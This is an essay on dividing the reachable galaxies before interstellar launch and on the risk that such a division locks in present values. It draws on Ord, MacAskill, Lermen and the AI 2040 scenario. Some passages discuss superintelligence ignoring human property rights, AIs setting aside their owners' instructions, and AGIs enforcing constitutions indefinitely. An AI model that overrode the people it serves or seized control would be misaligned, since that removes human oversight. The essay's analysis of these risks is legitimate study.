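# Dividing the Reachable Galaxies Early and the Risk of Freezing Present Values

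## What would be divided, and why divide it in advance

An early division of the universe is an agreement, made before anyone launches probes to other stars, on who will own which distant resources. Writers on the long-term future have taken up the idea mostly because they expect advanced AI to make such launches possible much sooner than people used to think. The parties, or claimants, might be states, individuals or ideological movements, and each would receive a share, called its allotment. Supporters hope that settled ownership would keep claimants from racing to seize galaxies. Critics reply that the agreement would commit almost everything humanity could ever own to the values people happen to hold when they sign, before moral argument has had time to improve them.

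### How much there is to divide

The expansion of space is speeding up. Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups, but the gaps between groups are growing, and nothing sent from Earth today could ever reach a group beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years for a signal travelling at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it (he calculated 17.5 billion and rounded up because galaxy counts are uncertain), containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones we can currently observe.

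Ord's sphere is an upper limit on the reachable universe, the set of galaxies that probes launched from Earth could ever reach. The radius within reach is proportional to the probes' speed, and the volume to the cube of that speed, so probes that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million.

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies within reach. Each year the edge of the reachable universe moves inward by about one light-year, and about three galaxies, roughly one part in 5 billion of the total, pass out of reach for good. A million years of waiting loses 0.02% of the reachable universe, 50 million years loses 1%, and a billion years loses around 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way, remain. The percentages barely change with the speed of the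 probes. Ord concludes that a year of delay makes up for this loss if it improves what a civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. His figures assume the standard cosmological model, and he warns that they would have to be recalculated if the expansion turned out not to accelerate. They also leave aside the possibility that some of these galaxies are already inhabited.

Distance also affects what it means to own a galaxy. Ord calculates that a traveller moving at the speed of light can return, or send a signal home, only from within half the radius of the reachable region. That inner region has an eighth of the volume and contains around 2 billion galaxies. People who stay on Earth and own a galaxy farther away will never hear how its settlement went. They exercise their ownership by choosing what the probe carries and what instructions it follows, and by sending further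 messages before the galaxy becomes unreachable.

### The race incentive

A civilisation that acted as one would have almost no reason to hurry, because by Ord's figures it would lose only two parts in 100 million of the reachable galaxies by waiting a century. Rival parties have more reason to hurry if whoever arrives first keeps what it takes, because each can then expect to gain by launching first. This expected gain is the race incentive.

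Take two parties, A and B, and one galaxy that each values at 100. Each can launch now, in a hurry, or wait until it has finished preparing. Haste costs 20, which covers fuel burned for extra speed, worse probes and less thought about what to put on them. If both parties make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one launches now, it gets the galaxy for certain. With these illustrative numbers the parties can expect the following, A's figure first:

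| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A launches now** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

A does better by launching now, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 80 by launching and 50 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 30 by launching and 0 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both launch and each gets 30, although each would have gotten 50 if both had waited. This happens whenever launching early uses up less than half of the galaxy's value for each party. Together, the two can therefore waste nearly all of that value while each still does better by launching than by waiting.

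If A and B agree beforehand that each owns half the galaxy and that arriving first doesn't establish ownership, A gets 50 by waiting and 30 by launching now, whatever B does, so A no longer has a reason to rush.

The split need not be equal. Each party expects 30 from the race, so any split that gives both at least 30 leaves neither worse off. But a party with a lead will hold out for more. If A would win the race two times in three, racing is worth about 47 to A and about 13 to B, so A has no reason to sign for less than 47. A division that both sides accept freely will therefore tend to reflect the balance of power when they sign, which is one reason to sign early, while nobody knows who will be ahead.

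*Space governance*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers another reason to divide the galaxies early. Any particular nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so governments discount far-off gains steeply and may readily concede distant galaxies to signal goodwill. The profile admits that it is not obvious whether this works in practice. It also explains why the window might be short. Small, fast probes could build settlements at their destination and then build more probes, so a single burst of launches might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that if AI compresses a century of economic growth into a decade, developing space within two decades is no longer implausible. The race could also begin inside the solar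 system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points to unowned resources there, which a country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab to make that lead last.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies but leaves large-scale private use unsettled. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have begun to address private use with their own property laws.

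An agreement removes the race incentive only if each party believes the other cannot take the galaxy anyway, which is hard to ensure. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an aggressor who conquers an occupied galaxy. Its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of the attack and prepare a response, and each would prefer not to get involved. Punishment after the fact would not work at that distance, so whatever enforces the agreement has to travel with the probes. More fundamentally, Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks it naive to expect property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at all. If he is right, a signed division leaves the parties in the situation shown in the table above.

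### The division in *AI 2040*

The best-known recent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Decisions about space follow, but before any interstellar launch, so the plan counts as an early division even though it comes late in the development of AI.

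In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says that the superintelligences solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions and then, in consultation with human governments, help to plan humanity's future among the stars. He says the team put this material in an epilogue and a space governance supplement because they worried that discussing which kind of auction decides who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

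Most of these details about the terms come from readers of those two documents. Everyone receives a claim, which a commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* puts at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe per person in expectation, or about two galaxies each on Ord's count. People may sell their claims for assets on Earth, so the rich could end up with far more than two galaxies. Critics of the epilogue attack this outcome, while the epilogue presents it as tolerable. According to the same critics, the supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, the scenario's writers also mention releasing shares in stages over centuries, and the epilogue includes a plan to give a tenth of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The critics also report that the supplement's writers see the danger in bargaining, because people who expect the future to go to whoever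 is strong when the division happens will spend the crucial years building strength instead of cooperating on safety.

Owners may do as they like within their galaxies, subject to a few universal rules. Commenters single out two of these, the bans on slavery and torture. The supplement says that defining even these precisely may take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In a passage that Forethought quotes, the supplement suggests enforcing property rights by having every probe carry a superintelligent guard, which would stop the new colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others.

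Rules of this sort forbid the worst uses of a galaxy but still allow poor ones. One participant in the discussion argued that much of the world's population holds to some form of religious or secular fundamentalism, and that even if nobody is tortured in the galaxies such people receive, the value those galaxies could otherwise have held is lost. Another replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out contest of ideologies for the future, and that agreeing to live and let live has served the world's religions better than fighting did. This is a good argument against such a contest but a weaker one for allotting the galaxies soon, since people can live and let live without yet deciding who owns which galaxies.

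A different commenter asked why, if the AIs are good enough at philosophy to say exactly what torture is, the delegates don't have them work out the rest of morality first and negotiate the treaty afterwards. One of the scenario's writers largely agreed. He said that relying on the AIs was "basically the right move" and that the team had sketched a concrete settlement to show what a solution might look like. He also conceded that making AIs this competent at philosophy may be very difficult, and said he wished the team had thought about it more carefully. So the epilogue is better read as an illustration of where reflection might end than as a draft for delegates to sign beforehand. How well the plan withstands the objection about present values depends heavily on whether that reflection happens and is done well.

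### The precedent of 1494

People who worry about hasty decisions of this kind often cite the Treaty of Tordesillas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within fifteen months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line down the Atlantic, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain would get the lands west of the line and Portugal those to the east, except for territory under a Christian monarch. The negotiators had almost no maps, only reports of one voyage to the Caribbean, and Columbus maintained until his death that he had reached Asia.

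The parallel holds in several ways. Two powers able to expand divided places they had not seen, which settled a contest before it became a war. They left out everyone else, including the people who lived there. The effects lasted longer than the signatories could have foreseen. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because the eastern bulge of South America fell on Portugal's side.

The comparison with the Treaty of Tordesillas fails on knowledge, but this is little comfort. Astronomers can already estimate the number of galaxies to within a modest factor, which is far more than the crowns of 1494 knew about the Americas. But the signatories of a cosmic treaty would lack a settled view of what the galaxies should be used for. The negotiators at Tordesillas had no such view of the lands they divided, and their moral assumptions, above all that a Christian king need not respect the claims of non-Christian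 peoples, now look worse than their errors in geography.

The comparison with the Treaty of Tordesillas also fails on enforcement and correction. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the treaty's line and planted colonies where they pleased. Portuguese settlers pushed far west of it, and in 1750 the Treaty of Madrid replaced it with borders closer to where people lived. Later generations could partly undo this bad division because ships kept crossing the same ocean and rivals kept arriving. A division of galaxies with a superintelligent guard on each probe would be much harder to ignore, and the chance to renegotiate would disappear as the galaxies drifted out of one another's reach. If the equal shares in *AI 2040* survived the bargaining, a cosmic treaty would at least begin more fairly than the one between Spain and Portugal.

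### The objection

The fear behind the objection is value lock-in: a state in which one set of values governs resources for so long that later argument cannot change it. A treaty is not the only road there. *The most important thing we'll ever do* attaches the danger to whoever reaches space first, and 80,000 Hours to whoever decides which values and institutions the early probes take with them. The complaint against early division is that it would bring lock-in about deliberately, by a lawful act with everyone's signature on it, at a time when moral inquiry has barely started. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises, and the conclusion that an early division would give nearly all future resources to mistaken values for good needs every one of them:

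1. A division gives control. Whoever holds an allotment decides what happens there.
2. Claimants use that control to serve the values they hold at the time of the division, or values close to them.
3. That use becomes permanent. Once the probes have arrived and built what their owners told them to build, no later argument changes it.
4. Present values are probably mistaken, in ways that further moral reflection could correct.

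## How owning galaxies could make present values permanent

Nobody can test the first three of these premises directly, because nobody has owned a galaxy or built an institution that lasted a million years. They rest mostly on arguments about what advanced AI will make possible, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

### Holders, rules and values

Dividing the galaxies could fix who owns them, what rules the owners must follow, or what values guide how the owners use their resources. These are easy to confuse because most imagined treaties would fix all three to some degree.

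Suppose a treaty gives a galaxy to the Netherlands, forbids any sale, and leaves every other clause open to amendment. Only the ownership is permanent, so Dutch voters can change how the galaxy is used, for example from a nature reserve to one enormous computer and back, for as long as their orders can reach it.

Suppose instead that anyone may buy the galaxy, but AI guards enforce a ban on slavery that no later vote can repeal. The galaxy might pass from the Dutch to a church and then to a chess federation, each with its own plans for it, but the ban would be permanent.

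Values could become permanent even if ownership and rules did not. Suppose anyone may buy the galaxy and the signatories can amend any rule, but everyone rich enough to buy belongs to a single movement, which designs its descendants to share its creed. The owners and rules could change, but each new owner would still build the same temples.

Permanent ownership of galaxies troubles critics only if the owners' values also stay fixed. But permanent rules can do harm in two ways. First, a rule can contain a moral mistake. A ban on slavery that defined slaves as biological humans, for example, would leave digital minds unprotected for as long as it was enforced. Second, a rule against interfering in other people's galaxies, even if sensible at the start, would prevent neighbours from stopping an owner's conduct after they had come to see it as wrong.

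Writers also differ on how fixed values must be before they count as locked in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the term to mean that the values controlling people's actions stop changing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a looser definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards.

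MacAskill, a philosopher, adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave is a mistake, because that definition misses rulers who could change their minds but never do. He asks readers to imagine that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. Either government might change dramatically over time, but which country came to dominate could still matter a great deal to the far future.

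The looser test makes the objection to early division easier to defend. A division can do lasting damage without stopping moral change if what a movement believes in a million years depends heavily on what it believed when it received its share. But the test also favours wide divisions over narrow ones. Finnveden and colleagues define *global* value lock-in as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt others. A treaty that gave eight billion people a share each would start with nearly the whole present range of values, in fixed proportions, while a treaty among three governments would start with a much smaller range.

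### Whether a share would give control

Simon Lermen's argument in *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026) challenges the premise that dividing the galaxies gives their owners control. Lermen was disputing a belief he had found among serious people, that OpenAI shares would soon trade for moons and galaxies, but his argument also applies to treaties. He says property lasts only while somebody has the power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weak, and the Spanish took their gold. A chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to himself would hardly resign because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him.

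Lermen also doubts that legal arrangements would protect anyone. A superintelligence that nominally respected contracts could still get people to sign everything away. If there were many AIs, they might recognise one another's property, as countries keep treaties, because war would often do more damage. But humans would not be parties to that arrangement, just as dogs that mark trees are not parties to human contracts.

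In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi answers at least part of this by proposing that AIs should own property themselves. An AI with savings would lose something if the legal system collapsed. It would also worry that, once seizing property became normal, somebody would seize its own. Assadi thinks this fear makes expropriation unattractive even when the victims are too weak to resist. Humans would then keep their property because they share one system with the AIs, which Lermen expects not to happen.

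This fear makes most sense for an AI that expects better ones to replace it, since it will soon be among the weak itself. Once AI stops improving, the strongest systems have no successors to worry about, and a division of galaxies would have to hold for billions of years after that. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi discusses why even AIs that will never become obsolete might not end human property rights. A division of the universe depends most on that case, but his original argument is weakest there.

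If Lermen is right, an early division gives nobody control of the galaxies, so it can't lock in anyone's values. It also fails at its purpose of preventing a race, since a claimant who expects the treaty to collapse will race anyway. Lock-in could still happen, because whoever controls the most powerful AIs, or the AIs themselves, would decide what the galaxies are for, and the techniques that could preserve a human owner's values could preserve theirs too. Delegates who spent years bargaining over galaxies would have neglected the more important question of who, if anyone, controls those AIs.

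Lermen sees no reason why an AI that truly had humanity's interests at heart would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. Such an AI could set aside a bad division. Early division therefore threatens to fix present values mainly in a middle range of cases, where AIs faithfully carry out their owners' instructions and don't substitute their own judgement about what would be best. AI companies today are trying to build systems of roughly that kind, which follow their users' instructions within published limits.

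The treaty might also hold only for some claimants. If only the parties that control advanced AI can enforce their shares, a division that was broad on paper would leave the galaxies with a few owners. The universe could then have less variety of values than under the treaty as signed.

### From a share to a fixed use

Even if the AIs obey, an owner's instructions to a distant probe can have a permanent effect only if something keeps carrying them out for millions of years without deviating from them.

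MacAskill summarises how Finnveden and colleagues think a single dominant power could preserve a constitution for ever. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and report attempts to build disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, in several places. Because later AGIs may change as they learn, the power would also reload the original from time to time to check that they still have their first goal. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

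Keeping several copies of a record and comparing them regularly can make its loss much less likely. For illustration, suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any century. A lone copy will almost certainly become corrupted within a million years. Suppose instead that five copies are compared once a century, and any that disagree with the majority are overwritten. The record is then lost only if three or more copies become corrupted in the same century. If they fail independently, the chance of that is about one in 100 million per century, or one in 10,000 over the million years. Independence is a strong assumption, and the comparisons would not detect a flaw that all five copies share.

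The procedure also preserves mistakes. If the makers described their values slightly wrongly, or training gave the AGI a slightly different goal from the one they described, reloading the original will restore the error. An owner who wanted moral flexibility could use the same procedure to preserve that instead. MacAskill includes values that "contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time" among those that might persist. A probe could therefore carry an instruction to set aside the galaxy's resources, continue the moral inquiry and act on the result. The technology makes it possible to preserve an instruction for a very long time, but the premise that owners would use it to preserve their present opinions needs separate support.

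MacAskill thinks two countries could use the same method to make a treaty between them hold indefinitely, if each could verify that all the police and military AIs on both sides were loyal to it. That verification would require a way to read an AI's goals from its weights. He thinks some such treaties would probably benefit both countries by sparing them the losses of war, though these treaties need not last indefinitely. An early division of the galaxies enforced this way would fix who owns them and under what rules, but it would make present values permanent only if the owners kept their values.

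Owners may keep their values in force by staying alive. Until now, death has limited how long anyone could impose their values. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove that limit by curing ageing or by running minds as software. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, that government could last indefinitely.

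Even an immortal owner can't supervise most of the reachable galaxies, because they are too far away for a reply to come back to Earth. His instructions have to last there without him, so his immortality matters less than one might expect. An immortal owner can do more harm before the launch, when he can go on refusing to reconsider, and in the nearer galaxies, where he can correct any colony that starts to think differently.

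Owners can also choose their successors. MacAskill argues that most beings created after AGI will probably be AIs, and that their makers will decide what they want. With enough technology, parents could probably choose what their children want too. He thinks a future dictatorship would need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. The universal bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040* would have little effect in such a place, because the guards would find nobody who wanted to leave.

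The same power could stall moral change in free societies. Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. If moral progress works similarly, parents who design their children to share their own decent opinions may stop the process that would have corrected those opinions.

### Interference from outside

Outsiders could still change a colony that never changes from within, but distance makes this difficult. A fleet from ten million light-years away needs at least ten million years to arrive, and the people already there can use that time to fortify themselves with the resources of a whole galaxy. MacAskill lists lasting defence-dominance, in which defenders reliably beat attackers, among the conditions that could make a balance of power permanent.

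Nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage. In Forethought's essay on probe guards, the aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, which is why Forethought wants guards there in advance. If attack turns out to be easier than defence, the first owners' values might not last, but they would be replaced by the values of whoever was strongest. Critics of lock-in want the values with better arguments to win, and conquest wouldn't necessarily favour those.

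Distance protects colonies from force, but people on Earth could still try to persuade them. Messages travel at the speed of light, so people could keep sending moral arguments to a colony until the expansion of space carried it beyond the reach of signals, which for most of these galaxies would take billions of years. The arguments could change something only if somebody there was willing to listen. The settlers' own convictions might make them unwilling, or the owner might have told the colony's AI to disregard outside advice, which would block persuasion even in a nearby galaxy.

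Rulers have tried for thousands of years to make their values permanent and have always failed, but MacAskill argues that the obstacles that stopped them could disappear. Past rulers died, couldn't determine what the next generation would believe, and had no institutions they could trust after their deaths. New inventions, rebels and foreign rivals also kept upsetting their plans. New inventions, for example, could stop once society has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a single slot.

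This answers the claim that lock-in is impossible, but it doesn't show that lock-in is likely. MacAskill is more cautious about its likelihood than some of his readers, and says he isn't confident that these developments will occur. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much the possible futures still differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That would be a very large change for one century, but it would still leave most of the variance for later generations to settle.

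Lock-in can also develop gradually after the parties sign. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to develop the means to hold it for a hundred, and then for longer still. Similarly, owners of galaxies might start with weak claims that others could renegotiate, then use the early decades to acquire better guards, longer lives and more obedient successors. People who signed because the terms looked easy to change could find them hard to change a generation later.

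### Persons, states and ideologies

Whether owners would use their shares to serve the values they hold today depends partly on who they are, because some kinds of claimants change their minds more readily than others.

An individual owner is usually the easiest to persuade. Someone who owns a galaxy and reads a convincing book can change its planned use that afternoon, without a vote or a charter amendment. But people don't change their convictions very often or very deliberately, and MacAskill expects technology to let them stop changing altogether. Once people can edit their own beliefs and desires, a zealot could make himself certain of his religion regardless of the evidence. Others might, under social pressure, give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever their community calls racist or communist. Some desires would also be self-reinforcing, since a person who wants to obey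 a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting it, has no motive to undo the choice.

States change policy through elections, successions and sometimes revolutions. A democracy can reverse its policy every few years and has an opposition that argues for doing so. A dictatorship may change course overnight if the dictator changes his mind, but otherwise change has to wait until he dies or his soldiers stop obeying him. Neither will happen if he can live forever and has an army of loyal AIs.

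Ideological movements are likely to be the most rigid owners of galaxies, because shared beliefs define them. If a thousand believers own a galaxy each and three hundred lose their faith, three hundred galaxies get new uses. If the movement owns all thousand galaxies, the three hundred leave with nothing, and the remaining seven hundred agree with one another more than the thousand did. Movements do change through reinterpretation and schism. For example, churches that once forbade lending at interest no longer do. But an AI that could recite the founders' intentions on request would make reinterpretation much harder.

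The premise that owners will keep their present values is weakest for individuals who have no firm doctrine, and strongest for movements and for people who have already fixed their own beliefs. Giving galaxies to individuals therefore leaves owners more room to change their minds than giving the same galaxies to governments or creeds, at least until the owners learn how to edit their own values.

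### A permanent share for a dictator

Some readers of *AI 2040* worry less about eccentric individuals than about a treaty that permanently gives a dictatorship a fraction of space. If a treaty divided the reachable galaxies among countries by population, China would get about a sixth of them, or more than 3 billion on Ord's count. If the government held that share and the treaty barred anyone from interfering, a single ruler, or a copy of him, could have arbitrary power over everyone who ever lived there. One reader guessed that this could be as many as 10⁵² people, and found the prospect alarming even if those people's lives were good on the whole.

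The worry combines all three kinds of permanence. The treaty fixes the holder and the rule against interference, and the ruler's long life or designed subjects fix the values. It is unclear how bad the result would be. A dictator might not want to do anything terrible with billions of galaxies, and might use them inefficiently for projects of little value to anyone. That would waste most of what the galaxies could have offered, but it would not fill them with suffering.

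*AI 2040* gives claims to individuals, so ordinary Chinese citizens would hold most of China's share and could disagree with their government about what to do with it. But a commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the plan treats "China" as one actor. A small group of leaders would have to sign the treaty, and it could leave them with less power, even over their own people, even if it made the average citizen much richer. They would have good reason to ask for shares in the state's name, or for a say in how citizens use theirs. Individual claims protect against permanent dictatorship only if someone can enforce them against the claimant's own government until the probes leave.

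Leaving dictatorships out of the division would not solve the problem either, because a government with no share would have a strong reason to race for one.

### Whether dogmatic settlers would change

Participants in the same discussion disagreed over whether religious or political dogmatists would remain dogmatic once they had galaxies of their own. A commenter who defended the epilogue's live-and-let-live approach would be surprised if such settlers kept one particular dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, or even a few hundred. On that view, the first settlers' beliefs hardly matter, because trillions of years of cultural evolution would swamp them.

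Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked what would stop people from using AI to keep their beliefs from changing. He suggested that believers could tell their AI assistants to "keep me faithful to X" and compete with one another to show loyalty by doing so. The defender accepted that some of this would happen but expected it to involve only a small part of the universe, because it would require people with an odd combination of traits. They would have to be orthodox in religion, be "strategic about the singularity" (the period of very rapid change that advanced AI might bring), and want their beliefs never to evolve.

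The reply was that no strategy is necessary, because once an AI assistant can competently lock in someone's faith, somebody among billions of believers will ask for it and others will imitate them, just as earlier methods of enforcing faith spread. The commenter who first objected to giving galaxies to fundamentalists went further and expected AI-assisted lock-in to be the norm among them, because their communities already encourage them to avoid situations where they might question their faith.

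The past rate of religious change is weak evidence about people who have asked a capable AI to prevent such change. Religions have changed a great deal over a few centuries, which supports the defender, but they changed because believers died, taught their children imperfectly and met outsiders. The assistants would exist partly to remove those causes.

Irreversibility matters even more than the number of people who start. Ordinary piety rises and falls because people lapse, but an AI-enforced pledge prevents lapses, so the number of pledged believers can only grow. Suppose 1% of a community makes the pledge, the number doubles every twenty years at first, and growth slows only as the community runs out of people to convert. More than half would be bound within about 130 years, well inside the few centuries in which the defender expects dogma to soften. These figures are invented, and if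 imitation were much slower, or if most people found the pledge repellent, the unpledged majority would have drifted away from the dogma long before the pledge reached them. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the pledge would spread, and nobody has data on that yet.

The defender also argued, without relying on the rate, that even people who enforced a creed on themselves would probably discover beautiful and unfamiliar kinds of experience over a billion years, because a creed leaves most of life undecided. This is plausible for a creed that governs worship and diet, but less so for one that dictates what kinds of beings may exist or forbids people to change themselves, because such rules would determine most of what a galaxy could contain.

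The defender also suggested a possible universal rule that nobody may bind themselves permanently without some awareness of what they are giving up. This would stop people from making the pledge casually or under a misunderstanding, but not a believer who knows exactly what they are giving up and regards the sacrifice as part of the pledge's merit.

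## When a division is premature, and what moral reflection could add

Even if owners could make their present values permanent, this would be a loss only if people would otherwise have found better ones. The objection's fourth premise is that further moral reflection would have led people to better values. People today might be wrong about how galaxies should be used and still have no reason to postpone a division, if no amount of reflection would ever reveal the mistake.

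A choice is premature when the expected improvement from waiting outweighs the losses from delay. A premature choice can still turn out well, as when two people marry a week after meeting and stay happy for life. Whether dividing the galaxies soon would be premature depends on how much people would learn by waiting, whether they would act on it, and what could go wrong in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

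In the 1970s, economists worked out why it can be valuable to delay an irreversible decision, with wilderness in mind. Suppose a government can build on a wild valley now or decide later. Building is irreversible, nobody yet knows how much later generations will care about wild valleys, and more information will come with time. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving the valley is then worth more than it would seem to a planner who ignored the prospect of learning, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra worth quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Writers on the far future usually call it option value. Quasi-option value exists only where there is uncertainty,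 irreversibility and a chance to learn.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much moral reflection could add when galaxies are at stake. Suppose two moral views about the best use of galaxies are equally likely to be right. Following the right view is worth 1, and following the wrong one is worth 0.1. A civilisation that chooses now has an expected value of 0.55. If it reflects first, and reflection finds the right view 80% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Waiting is therefore better unless it destroys more than about 33% of the value at stake, since 67% of 0.82 is about 0.55.

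Other assumptions give other limits:

| Illustration | Choose now | Reflect first | Largest loss worth bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, reflection right 80% of the time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 33% |
| Two views, reflection right 51% of the time | 0.55 | 0.559 | 1.6% |
| Two views, reflection no better than chance | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |
| Two views, but the wrong one is still worth 0.9; reflection right 80% of the time | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3% |
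| A hundred views, reflection raises the chance of finding the right one from 1% to 5% | 0.109 | 0.145 | 25% |

The loss from the expansion of space is tiny by comparison. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, expansion would take well over a billion years to remove 33% of the reachable galaxies. Even reflection that was right only 51% of the time would justify a delay of tens of millions of years, if losing galaxies were the only drawback of waiting.

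While everyone waits, somebody might seize the galaxies on behalf of the wrong view. In the first illustration, waiting is worse than dividing early once the chance of this exceeds 37.5%, even if an early division would have held perfectly. Because the risk accumulates, that limit allows just under half a percent per century over a 10,000-year wait, and only about one in 20,000 per century over a million years. No political arrangement has been shown to be nearly that stable. The danger in a long wait is therefore mostly political, and a short reflection that improves people's judgement a little may be better than a very long one that improves it a lot.

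Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning, meaning that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds on the valley. But some moral knowledge might come only from trying out new kinds of life, in which case a civilisation that stayed at home would learn less than one that experimented. Experiments needn't use many galaxies, though. Settling a few nearby stars and stopping there would leave almost all of the 20 billion galaxies untouched.

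### The case that present values are wrong

The usual evidence comes from history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) stresses that these arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and that often even the victims did not see them as wrong. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill's favourite example is Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet thought slavery justified because some people could not have good things in life without it.

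Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present has moral catastrophes too. They suspect that the misery of the tens of billions of animals farmed every year may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Readers who don't care about farm animals can usually point to another catastrophe. A pro-life Christian sees more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. These people can't all be right, but if any one of them is, most of the others are missing an enormous moral problem.

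A sceptic can answer that history looks like moral progress only because people today judge it by their own values. Even if values drifted without improving, each generation would think its values better than its ancestors'. The record of abandoned beliefs can't refute this alone. But some old views were mistaken by standards their holders accepted. Defenders of slavery made false claims about the abilities of enslaved people, and a slaveholder who cared about the truth would have had reason to change his mind on learning that the claims were false. At least this kind of error can be corrected, and present beliefs about animals or digital minds could easily contain errors like it.

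Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a galaxy's owner could make a small moral mistake and still use the galaxy well, because they think the value of a future may be the product of several factors, not their sum. Similarly, they say, someone in chronic pain may be little better off than the average person, even if everything else in their life is going beautifully.

In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the factors. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of that. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of 0.1, the same as the wrong view in the first illustration above.

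The factors they have in mind are questions that any owner of a galaxy would have to answer, at least implicitly. How many people should live there, and how long should each live? May people own the digital minds they create? Is a life good because it feels good, or because it contains knowledge, friendship and achievement? Today these two accounts of a good life mostly recommend the same things, since money, health and education help on both. An owner who could design the inhabitants from scratch would have to choose between them. Depending on which account is right, filling a galaxy with blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody might achieve almost everything of value or almost nothing, and the same is true of filling it with striving artists and scientists.

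The model's average value depends heavily on its assumptions. If success on one question were perfectly correlated with success on the others, the average would rise from 0.03 to about 0.17. If the factors added up instead of multiplying, the average would be 0.5 and no single mistake could remove more than a fifth of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill present the model as one plausible picture, not a measurement.

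They therefore also ask which moral theories would be "easygoing", meaning satisfied by a wide range of futures. If value grows in proportion to resources, a future must use nearly all the reachable galaxies in nearly the best way to achieve most of the value it could. Theories that cap the total value of the universe imply much the same, since the universe is probably so large that humanity's contribution hardly moves it toward the cap. If a theory instead caps the good humanity can do at a level one very pleasant solar system could approach, more galaxies add little good. But if it caps good and bad separately and treats them alike, one solar system's worth of bad things among all the reachable stars is enough to lose half the achievable value. The remaining easygoing theories subtract bad from good before applying a low cap. Oddly, under these theories, when good and bad are nearly equal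 across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system can raise the total from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal.

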